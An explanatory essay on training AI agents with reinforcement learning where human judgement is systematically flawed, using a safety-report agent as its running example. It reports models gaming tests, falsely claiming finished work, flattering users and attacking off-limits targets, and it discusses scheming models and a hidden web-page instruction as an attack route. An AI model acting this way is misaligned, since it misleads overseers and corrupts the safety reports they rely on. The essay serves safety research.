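# Reinforcement learning on tasks beyond human ability, and failures that cannot be undone

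## What it means to train an agent on a task no person can do

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, receives a numerical score, and is adjusted so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Many of the method's best-known early successes came in games, which have built-in scores. Developers of large language models now use it to train agents that write software, prove theorems and carry out research, and some of that work is beyond what any person can do or reliably grade. Each attempt still gets a score, and if the scores are wrong in some regular way, the agent learns the error along with the skill. If people act on its output before anyone finds the error, the harm may be impossible to undo.

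### Agent, reward and judge

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give the standard formal picture. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent takes an action, such as a keystroke or the movement of a motor, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. Its policy is the rule that turns the history so far into a probability for each possible next action. Reinforcement learning adds a reward to the observation, a single number r, and training looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

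E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

E stands for the average over all random outcomes. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is near 1, distant rewards count almost in full, and when it is 0, only the next reward counts.

The formula doesn't specify where r comes from. The rules of a board game supply it, but no rule does so for medical advice or a research report, so developers use a judge, either a person who grades the output or a second model trained to imitate such a person. Leike and colleagues call the second model a reward model. Developers use one because an agent needs far more grades than people have time to give. The person also only has to evaluate outcomes, and the training algorithm works out which of the agent's many actions led to them.

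True reward is how good an output really is by the developer's considered wishes, whether or not anyone can measure it. Measured reward is the number that training uses, such as a judge's grade or the share of tests that a program passes. Training raises measured reward, so if some output has high measured reward and low true reward, a good enough search is liable to find it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines reward hacking as earning high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. This definition includes cases where the designer does not understand what the system is doing and is, for now, satisfied with it.

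### Doing, judging and checking

The phrase "beyond human ability" can refer to doing a task, judging a finished result by looking at it, or checking the result later by acting on it and seeing what happens. People may have some of these abilities and lack others. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) illustrates the difference between judging and checking with a cake recipe. An expert who reads the recipe and grades it is judging, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is checking, even though both signals come from a person.

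Plans for training agents past human skill usually rely on judging a result being easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume this for many tasks. They note that it fails when the result is a bare yes-or-no answer, because the judge can evaluate that only by working out the answer, but they expect judging to be easier again once the judge can also ask for an explanation. A report that a model is safe is essentially a yes-or-no answer with a long explanation, so much depends on whether people can evaluate the explanation.

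| Task | Can a person do it? | Can a person judge the result? | Can the world check it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the best players at Go | Not at the level of the best programs | Often not move by move, but the rules settle who won | Yes, by the end of the game |
| A formally checked proof | Often not | A program verifies every line | Hardly needed |
| A large software change | Yes, slowly | In part | Mostly, as people use it, though some faults appear late |
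| A report that the next model is safe | In part, and with errors | Not reliably | Only by deploying the model |

Mathematical proof is the easiest case. AlphaProof, a system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. By Silver and Sutton's account, it then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. No person had to find those proofs or even follow them. People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind, but that is a much smaller job.

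A large software change is harder to check. A team of people could write one, given time, but it is hard to read thousands of changed lines with full attention, and tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Many faults are therefore found only once the software is in use. Most of them show up then and someone repairs them, but a security hole may go unnoticed until an intruder finds it.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note its author wrote for colleagues on the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes a tradeoff between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a new drug on patients gives direct feedback but may kill someone, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may mislead. The developer of a trading agent can start with a pretend wallet, move to a real one and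 then to the valuation of a whole company, and learn something at each level of risk. The author suspects that alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, has no such middle ground, because nobody can deploy a dangerous superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust the weights. The author treats this as an open question, and finding alignment tasks with both fairly safe and fairly direct feedback would change a good deal.

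### Move 37

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, shows how little human understanding matters when the reward is exactly right. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, its developers first showed it thousands of expert games, then had it play thousands more against versions of itself. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game went against all conventional teaching. AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose that move, according to Google Arts & Culture. Top players thought it was a blunder until after the game, when they understood that it was brilliant.

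DeepMind rewarded the agent for the result of each game. In Go, the result is all the developer wants, so the measured reward matches the true reward, and a strategy that wins reliably is a good one even if people can't follow it. If DeepMind had instead used experts' grades for each move as the reward, the experts would have marked Move 37 down, and the agent would have learned not to play it.

An agent trained with an exact reward can still fail. In the fourth game, Lee Sedol beat AlphaGo with an equally improbable move, move 78. But the failure was recorded as a loss, which is the signal that training needs, and the only harm was one lost game of Go.

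Without an exact reward, a baffling move is ambiguous. According to Farquhar and colleagues, either the strategy is good and people had never discovered it, or it is bad and the reward was wrong in a situation nobody had foreseen. They add that developers cannot in general assume that people will notice they are in this position, let alone tell which explanation is right. In 2018, Leike and colleagues had used the same move to draw a similar contrast between a brilliant solution that no human would have recommended and an agent that scores well by exploiting a bug in its simulator, two cases that can look identical from the score alone.

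### From expensive judgement to flawed judgement

The worry about how to judge an agent's behaviour has changed since researchers first described it as a problem of expense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five ways machine learning could cause accidents and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. One was reward hacking, in which a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. Two others were distributional shift, where a system meets situations unlike those in its training, and safe exploration, the problem of trying things out without doing irreparable damage. A fourth was scalable oversight, which is needed when the designer can evaluate the robot's behaviour, for example by asking the office staff whether they have lost anything, but finds it too expensive to do so often. The robot then has to learn from few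 answers that it may throw away a stray sweet wrapper but must keep a stray phone.

Two years later Leike and colleagues anticipated domains "too complex for humans to evaluate directly", where human evaluation would be expensive and people would also lack the competence to do it unaided. They proposed that agents trained earlier should help people evaluate the next ones.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, so anyone can verify success and experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

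Fuzziness alone does little harm. People easily recognise a picture of a bus, though it is hard to specify what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues count ordinary writing as another fuzzy task on which human feedback is a sound training signal, and they call such tasks easy to supervise. The dangerous tasks are those that are hard to supervise, which they define as tasks where human judgement of the output is *systematically* flawed. Random errors by many judges largely cancel over thousands of grades, but training reinforces a mistake that most judges make in the same direction. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* already makes a similar complaint from practice, that outputs are getting better at seeming good faster than at being good, especially where checking is hard.

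Scientists make many judgements that are hard to supervise, and science has mostly survived them. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Their belief was reasonable, since every other wave they knew of travelled in a medium, but it was wrong, and Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 corrected it. Physics can recover from poor judgement because its hypotheses are easy to test. In psychology, where testing is harder, this correction works less well.

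Bowkis and colleagues mainly have in mind the task of writing an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The writer has to decide how much an honesty test or a probe of the model's internals reveals about behaviour that nobody has been able to observe, and also has to combine many such results whose errors may share a cause. Both judgments are fuzzy and hard to supervise. If the estimate is too optimistic, the developer may deploy the model before anyone finds the error, by which time correcting it would be too late.

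Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relied on this distinction in August 2026 when it described automated researchers that repair one alignment failure at a time. It considers them comparatively safe because the success of a repair is measured by an objective benchmark rather than by fallible human judgment. That is a fair reason, but somebody still had to decide that the benchmark captures the failure, and that decision is fuzzy.

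### Why developers train past human judgement anyway

David Silver and Richard Sutton, both pioneers of reinforcement learning, argue forthrightly for training agents beyond human ability. Systems that imitate people need good human data, and in their view the best of it is running out. Imitation also cannot supply new theorems or technologies, which are by definition absent from the human record. Having experts grade an agent's work does not solve this, because the agent cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton call this an "impenetrable ceiling". They imagine an agent trained on the human thought of five thousand years ago, which might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of three hundred years ago, which would use Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by experiment, and an agent would have to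 do the same.

They propose replacing prejudgement with grounded rewards, which are signals from the consequences of an action, such as measured carbon dioxide, the tensile strength of a material, or a pupil's exam result. A learned reward function would select and combine these signals to suit the user's goal, and would be corrected over time according to the user's satisfaction.

Human feedback does limit what an agent can learn, but the limit is higher than Silver and Sutton suggest when they write that agents trained on it "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". If judging is easier than doing, as Leike and colleagues assume, such agents can learn anything people can recognise as good, which is often well beyond what people can produce. AlphaGo's Move 37 was beyond even what people could recognise.

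"The Era of Experience" acknowledges that agents that act alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to step in, and that agents that reason in unfamiliar ways may be harder to interpret. Its main reassurance is that people can often correct a bad reward function step by step, as they do when they notice somebody gaming a target, though with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". This assumes that the harm becomes visible while there is still time to respond, which is not the case with the safety report. The reply *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* strongly rejects the idea that the remaining problem is straightforward.

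Another, plainer motive is the need for labour. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), points out that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in a short time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. *Alignment is not solved* reports that some of this work has already shifted to AI, with Claude taking over almost all the writing of research code and most of the reading of transcripts during 2025.

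### An agent that reports on the next model

A developer might ask a research agent whether the next model is safe to deploy. The agent can do in twelve hours what would take a skilled person one to two weeks. It reads the literature, designs and runs experiments, and returns a report concluding that the model is safe. A human researcher reads the report and approves or rejects it, and that verdict becomes the reward in training. People could do most of the agent's work themselves given enough time, but nobody can reliably infer from the results whether the model is safe.

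The speed is assumed, but working systems already resemble this. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a first draft. All five runs finished without research advice from any person. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a fleet of agents that submits a couple of hundred findings in about sixteen hours. The fleet's builders have tried metric scores, surveys of researchers and detailed reading of transcripts, but they still find it challenging to judge how good a run was.

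People can still judge some of this work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 survey respondents had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Human experts found real faults in the results, such as traits that looked hand-picked, and the agents acknowledged some of the same weaknesses in their own final reviews. But having experts examine two projects is very different from routine supervision. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) warns that in complex systems the recorded reasoning steps and tool calls are too extensive for people to review, so in practice the judge sees mainly the report.

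Amodei and colleagues thought in 2016 that a system that only makes recommendations has relatively limited potential to cause harm. The research agent only hands over a document, but that document determines whether a far more capable system goes into use, and that system may then help assess its own successor.

Anyone who has to train such an agent, or rule on whether a developer can do so safely, has the following to work out, in this order:

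1. how training on approval produces errors that people approve;
2. how to tell these failures apart from those that come from unfamiliar situations or from an attacker;
3. whether anyone could undo a given failure once it had happened;
4. what to reward, measured outcomes or steps that a person approves;
5. how far critics, smaller subtasks and debates between models can help people judge;
6. how far to rely on what the agent learned from tasks that people can judge;
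7. how to test the oversight before relying on it;
8. which irreversible actions to limit, and when to stop;
9. which of the answers have evidence behind them, and which stay open.

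## How training on such tasks produces errors that people approve

A reviewer who grades a research agent's safety reports will reject some for visible faults, such as a wrong calculation or a missing control experiment, and the agent will learn to make fewer of these mistakes. The reviewer will also miss some faults. For example, an honesty test proves little if the model could tell it was being tested, and a busy reviewer may not think to check for this. If the reviewer approves a report with that fault, training rewards it just as it would a sound report. After many thousands of reports, visible faults are rare, and most of the remaining errors are ones the reviewer misses.

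Training can produce errors that people approve even if the agent does not intend to mislead anybody. The agent's errors only have to vary, and the judge has to miss some kinds more often than others.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 30% of the agent's reports before training are correct, 60% are plainly wrong and 10% are convincingly wrong. The judge approves 90% of the correct reports, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 95% of the convincingly wrong ones. Convincingly wrong reports can score slightly better than correct ones because an honest report often has to admit doubts that a wrong one can leave out.

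A common idealisation of reinforcement learning reweights each type of output according to its approval:

new share of a type = old share × exp(b × approval of that type) ÷ Z

Z is the total that makes the new shares add up to 100%. b measures how strongly training favours approval, and at b = 0 the shares don't change. Developers usually reward an agent for approval and penalise it for drifting far from its original behaviour. Suppose they measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and multiply that penalty by 1/b. The mix of outputs with the highest total score is then exactly the one the formula gives, which is why the formula uses an exponential. A weak penalty corresponds to a large b.

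At b = 5, correct reports get a weight of 0.30 × e^4.5, which is about 27.0. Plainly wrong reports get 0.60 × e^0.5, about 1.0, and convincingly wrong ones get 0.10 × e^4.75, about 11.6. The weights add up to 39.6, so 68% of the reports are now correct.

| b | Correct | Plainly wrong | Convincingly wrong | Average approval | False approval rate | Share of approved reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
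| 0 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 42.5% | 22% | 36% |
| 5 | 68% | 3% | 29% | 89.5% | 88% | 31% |
| 20 | 52% | under 0.1% | 48% | 92.4% | 95% | 49% |
| 40 | 29% | under 0.1% | 71% | 93.6% | 95% | 72% |

Correctness rises and then falls because a type of output increases its share only while its approval rate is above average. (As b increases, each share changes at a rate equal to the share times the difference between its approval rate and the average.) At the start the average is 42.5%, so correct and convincingly wrong reports both gain share from plainly wrong ones. By b = 5 the plainly wrong reports have almost gone and the average is close to 90%. At about b = 5.4 the average passes 90%, the approval rate of correct reports, so training then starts to remove them.

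Average approval never goes down during training, because its rate of increase equals the variance of approval among the outputs, and a variance can't be negative. A developer who watches only approval therefore sees steady progress, even as the agent becomes less accurate than it was before training.

At b = 5, when the agent is close to its most accurate, the false approval rate has already jumped to 88%. This jump doesn't depend on convincing errors scoring better than the truth. If the judge approved only 85% of them, correct reports would eventually prevail, but the false approval rate would still rise from 21% to 76% by b = 5, because training first removes the errors that the judge can catch. So showing that training made the agent more accurate does not show that a reviewer could catch its remaining errors.

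Convincing errors begin to outnumber correct reports when b equals the natural logarithm of the starting ratio of correct reports to convincing errors, divided by the gap in their approval rates. Here that is ln(3) ÷ 0.05, or about 22. If only one report in a thousand had started out convincingly wrong, the crossing would come at about b = 114, so making convincing errors a hundred times rarer at the start delays it only about fivefold. With the original starting ratio, doubling the approval gap to ten points would bring the crossing forward to about b = 11. If the judge approved correct reports at least as often as convincing errors, the crossing would never happen.

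This simplified example has only three types of report, each with a fixed approval rate, while a real agent can learn new skills and new kinds of error. It may become better at research or at presenting correct research, and whether either is easier to learn than persuasion depends on the task. The judge in the example also never learns, though real developers retrain reward models and reviewers learn to recognize familiar tricks. Nobody can determine the value of b for a real training run, so the table cannot be used to predict when accuracy would start to fall.

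### The 2024 experiment and its re-examination

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether the tricks an agent uses to fool a reward model also work on people. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it usually uses a reward model. An agent that fools only the reward model does limited harm, because people who look at its output will reject it.

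The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, a small language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, from the APPS benchmark, a model wrote Python programs for difficult algorithmic problems. The question-answering model trained against two reward models in separate runs, one fitted to human verdicts on such arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. These tests stood in for a human judge, because people in a pilot study checked each program with about 2.4 simple tests of their own.

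Wen and colleagues then hired 35 evaluators through the freelance site Upwork and gave them the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Pay was higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones.

| Setting | Change in approval after training | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
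|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The false approval rates cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise of about 24 points on QuALITY and 18 on APPS does not come from a change in which questions it failed. Reduced effort by the evaluators does not explain the rise on APPS either, since they spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

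After training, the wrong outputs were harder for a hurried reader to recognize as wrong. The original question-answering model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently for its wrong answer and invented plausible statistics. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all of the evaluator's three to five tests, and their more tangled logic made the fault harder to find by reading. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

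Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in this experiment's code when they tried to build on it, as they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). During training, the code cut every QuALITY story to a few hundred tokens, and in about 86–88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the agents learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

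Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then reran one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward model. This time they gave both the agent and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the agent reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. Training still rewarded approval, but now the agent could find the right answer and the reward model could check it.

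They blame the reward hacking in the original runs entirely on the missing stories, which their results don't fully support. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed near chance but the hacking did not return, so some of the difference must come from the model or the prompting. They also didn't repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where they found a milder version of the same fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

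It is still true that people with the whole passage in front of them approved more wrong answers from the trained models. But the re-examination undermines the claim that ordinary, competent training produced those models, and therefore any use of the 24 points as an estimate of what such training does. The experiment mostly shows what an agent learns when it usually can't find the right answer and its judge can't check. Those conditions came from a flaw in the setup of the reading-comprehension task, but they may be normal when the task is to report on whether the next model is safe.

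### When the users are the judges

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll regard it as clearly true in theory that training on human feedback gives an agent an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in production, where the feedback came from users rather than paid annotators. The difference matters because users, unlike annotators, have no instructions to check the answer and may simply click on what they like.

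The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed doubtful plans and beliefs. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which had probably weakened the reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Before release, automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its manner was slightly off.

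Many people used the model at once, and the flattery was obvious to anyone who compared responses, so it was corrected quickly. A wrong conclusion in a safety report might take longer to catch, because only a few people would read the report and they would all see the same document.

### Why an agent's errors can be harder to spot than a person's

Human researchers make mistakes too, and reviewers miss many of them. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect this problem to be worse with agents, even when the agents have no hidden aims.

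One is the selection described above, which they call optimisation pressure. Human researchers also learn to write what reviewers like, but nobody adjusts their brains after every verdict, and they usually have their own reasons to care whether a result is true. An agent's errors are therefore more likely than a human researcher's to be ones that reviewers miss.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers learn where to look from experience with people. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", so the file name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Anyone who noticed this could fix it in seconds. Language models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information might leak through features that a human reviewer would not think to check. This reason is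 less clear-cut than the others, though, because mistakes that no person would make can be easy to spot simply because they look odd.

A single reviewer keeping up with the fleet of agents described earlier would have roughly five minutes per finding, about the same as the evaluators had in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. More output means more errors in total, and reviewers under pressure tend to trust automated work too readily.

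Some arguments may be too difficult for anyone to follow. A method for making a much more capable system safe might rest on unfamiliar concepts, or on patterns that an agent has picked up from more data than anybody could read. More time would help a reviewer get through a large number of findings, but it would not help with an argument like this. Reviewers would face this problem even if the agent were completely honest.

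Bowkis and colleagues also expect mistakes to spread once agents design the metrics as well as do the research. A flaw in a metric affects every later project that optimises for it, and errors shared by many reports are harder to account for than independent ones. All these claims rest on argument, as nobody has yet given reviewers equally good human and AI research on a hard-to-supervise task and counted which errors they missed. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many of today's errors are still fairly easy to catch.

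### What agents do when honest work cannot succeed

Developers have measured something close to this by giving agents impossible tasks. A typical task is to write a program that passes a set of tests that no legitimate program could pass. The honest response is to report that the task is impossible, but an agent that has learned to get approval may instead rig the tests or claim to have finished.

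Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and in 29% of its attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed that it had completed the task. Both models date from spring 2026.

Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating, but by very different amounts. According to All Things How, a technology site, the rate for Opus 4.7 fell to 12.5% when the prompt included such an instruction. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the rate fell from 37.5% to 20.0% for that model and from 45.0% to 37.5% for the older Opus 4.6. If a sentence in the prompt prevents most of the cheating, the model could presumably already tell cheating from honest work. That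 is encouraging for tasks where the developer can name the forbidden shortcut in advance, but much less so for a safety report, where the shortcut might be a favourable reading of ambiguous data.

Newer models do better on some of these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an evaluation built from the hardest or impossible problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises where the solver must capture a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI put a second flag in an off-limits part of the surrounding system. At the longest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. (OpenAI's launch page gives 48% for Sol and also 0% for Astra.) On coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often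 as Astra. When a search tool was not working, Sol failed to admit it ten times as often as Astra.

How reassuring this is depends on who or what did the detecting. In the hacking test, the computer system records whether an attack took place, so a model can't improve its score with an innocent-sounding explanation. OpenAI also didn't build training environments to match this test, though its training does penalise cheating elsewhere. The zero is therefore real evidence about the model's behaviour, but only in one kind of situation. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges with different rules. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

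Another result from the same card is weaker evidence. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model and used a monitor to flag misbehaviour. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. But the monitor relies heavily on the reasoning a model writes before acting, and OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's. Astra's lower count could therefore reflect both better behaviour and misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

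Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made slightly more false factual claims. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. This looks more like the b = 5 row of the worked example, but the resemblance is only suggestive because the card's summary doesn't attribute the result to any particular reward.

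A developer can give the research agent an impossible task without knowing it. If the next model is unsafe, no honest report can show that it is safe. In that case, a developer who approves mainly reassuring reports has given the agent the same kind of problem that a coding agent faces when its program cannot pass the tests.

### Are errors on hard tasks random?

One recent finding seems to point the other way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being erratic. They had each model attempt the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

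error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer lies from the right one, so if a model always picks the same wrong option, its error is all bias. Variance is how much the answers scatter around that average, and it accounts for most of the error when a model picks a different wrong option each time. Across science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, the longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. They were less consistent on the hardest questions, though that result was less clear.

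If this held for safety reports, the errors would be much easier to catch because they would be random. Suppose an agent reaches the right verdict on 70% of its attempts and its mistakes are independent. A majority vote over eleven attempts would then be right about 92% of the time. Even without a vote, a reviewer who saw the reports disagree would know that something was wrong. Hägele and colleagues showed this effect of averaging on science questions, using groups of up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. The variance fell in proportion to group size, while the bias did not change.

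Majority voting does not remove systematic errors. At b = 40 in the worked example, about eight of eleven reports on the same question would be convincingly wrong, and if those eight all concluded that the model was safe, the vote would confirm the mistake. Training contributes to this problem by making mistakes that reliably win approval more common and erratic mistakes that sometimes lose approval rarer.

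Hägele and colleagues explain why the finding doesn't extend to this case. They divide bias into a part that comes from the model failing to pursue its training objective and a part that comes from the objective differing from what the developer wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their experiments because the tasks had definite answers or automatic tests. They worry that when the objective is badly specified, this part would come to dominate as more capable models get better at achieving whatever they trained on. Approval from a flawed judge is a badly specified objective. The models they tested also date from 2025, before the systems that developers now use for research. They conclude that their results make work on reward hacking more important relative to other alignment research.

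A reviewer can also miss errors that are random. An agent might make a different mistake in every report while the reviewer approves each one. Those errors could be mostly variance by Hägele and colleagues' measure, yet someone who reads one report per question would catch none of them. To benefit from the randomness, a developer has to commission several independent reports on the same question and compare them before acting on any. That is practical for a document, even one that takes an agent twelve hours. It rarely works for an agent that acts on the world during its task, because the developer usually can't reset the world and let the agent try again, as Hägele and colleagues point out.

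## Telling these failures apart from distributional shift and adversarial attack

A developer who discovers that a safety report was wrong has to find out why before repairing the agent that wrote it. The agent may have faced a situation unlike any in its training, which is distributional shift. Somebody may have searched for an input that would make it fail, which is an adversarial attack. The reward could have been sound in both cases. If reviewers approved the error during training, however, the reward was wrong on ordinary inputs, and optimizing for that reward, rather than an attacker's search, produced the error.

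### Sorting failures by cause

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built test worlds in which this division is exact. Each world is a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent trains on a visible reward function, while a hidden performance function measures how well it does what the designers want. If the two functions are identical, any failure is a robustness problem, a category that includes distributional shift and adversaries. If they differ, it is a specification problem, a category that includes reward gaming, another name for reward hacking. The suite has no world for scalable oversight, which proved harder to build as a grid. Designers can write down exactly what they want in a grid, but nobody can do that for a good safety report.

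Amodei and colleagues describe a wrong objective as one that leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. Unlimited data would eliminate failures caused by distributional shift, because it would cover the new situation, but failures caused by a wrong objective would remain. They put scalable oversight in a separate group because the only obstacle there is the expense of obtaining verdicts, which would not matter if verdicts were unlimited. But more verdicts would not help if most judges make the same mistake, so a task that is hard to supervise for that reason belongs with the wrong objectives.

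Under distributional shift, an agent trained on a judge's verdicts did well in training, where measured reward agreed with true reward, but fails in situations that training did not cover. In an adversarial attack, the agent also does well on ordinary inputs, but an outside party searches for an unusual input that makes it fail. With a flawed reward, measured reward differs systematically from true reward on ordinary training outputs. The agent is already making the error when training ends, and the judge has approved it many times.

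These definitions depend on the rewards actually given in training. What the judge would have said about a situation that never came up can't have influenced the agent.

| | Distributional shift | Adversarial attack | Flawed reward on a hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the error first appear? | In situations that training did not cover | On inputs that an attacker chose or built | In ordinary training outputs |
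| Who or what searches for it? | Nobody | An outside party | The training algorithm |
| Does more data help? | Yes, if it covers the new situations | Against known attacks, less against new ones | Not if it comes from the same judge |
| Do better verdicts help? | Little, since the old ones were right | Little | Yes, this is the main remedy |
| Can people recognise the failure when they see it? | Usually | Usually | Often not |

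When the reward is flawed, more verdicts from the same reviewers only reinforce their mistakes. A developer is still likely to try more data first, because it is the usual remedy in machine learning.

### One wrong report with three possible histories

Suppose the agent reports that the next model is honest because it passed an honesty test, but the model recognised the test and behaves differently in use.

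The cause could be distributional shift. Every model that the agent assessed in training was too weak to recognise a test, so passing was good evidence of honesty. The reviewers were right to approve reports that relied on this evidence, and the agent learned a rule that worked for those models. The rule fails on the next model because that model is the first that can recognise a test.

The failure could also be an attack. The agent normally checks whether a model can recognise its tests, but this time it read a web page containing a hidden instruction to skip the check. Somebody who wanted the model released had tried many wordings on a copy of the agent until one worked. Without that page, the agent would have written a correct report. The attacker could even be the next model, if it is scheming and can put text where the agent will read it.

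Or the reward could be at fault. Many of the models in training could recognise tests, but the reviewers and most of the agent's reports didn't take this into account. A few early reports raised the problem, but they won approval less often, so they became rarer. The next model is similar to those in training, and nobody has interfered.

These failures, distributional shift and adversarial attack could all produce the same report, word for word. A careful reader might discover that the report is wrong, but would have to look at the training record or run an experiment to find out why.

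### Tests that separate the causes

A good first step is to have experts audit a random sample of the reports that the judge approved in training. They spend far longer on each report than the judge did and count the wrong ones. If the fault is common in this sample, the reward was flawed. If it appears only in later reports, the cause is more likely to be distributional shift or an attack.

The sample has to be fairly large. If experts find no fault in 60 reports, the true rate could still be close to 5%, because at that rate about one such sample in twenty would be clean (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). If the experts catch only half of the faulty reports, the true rate could be close to 10%. If they have the same blind spot as the reviewers, they will find nothing and the developer will wrongly blame distributional shift. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence unless somebody has measured how often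 the experts catch this kind of fault.

To test for an attack, the developer removes whatever an outsider could have altered, such as web pages, shared files and messages from other agents, and repeats the question. An attack is a likely explanation if the agent's answer is now correct and the error returns when the developer restores the suspect material. Each version needs several runs because an agent's answers vary between runs. This test doesn't prove intent, because an honest but mistaken research paper could have the same effect.

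Retraining gives stronger evidence but requires more resources. To test for a flawed reward, the developer keeps the same training situations, corrects the judge's wrong verdicts, and trains again from the same starting point. To test for distributional shift, the developer keeps the same judge and adds new situations, in this case models that can recognise tests. The added situations should remove the fault if the judge is sound, but if the judge has a blind spot, the agent will make the same mistake in them and win approval for it again.

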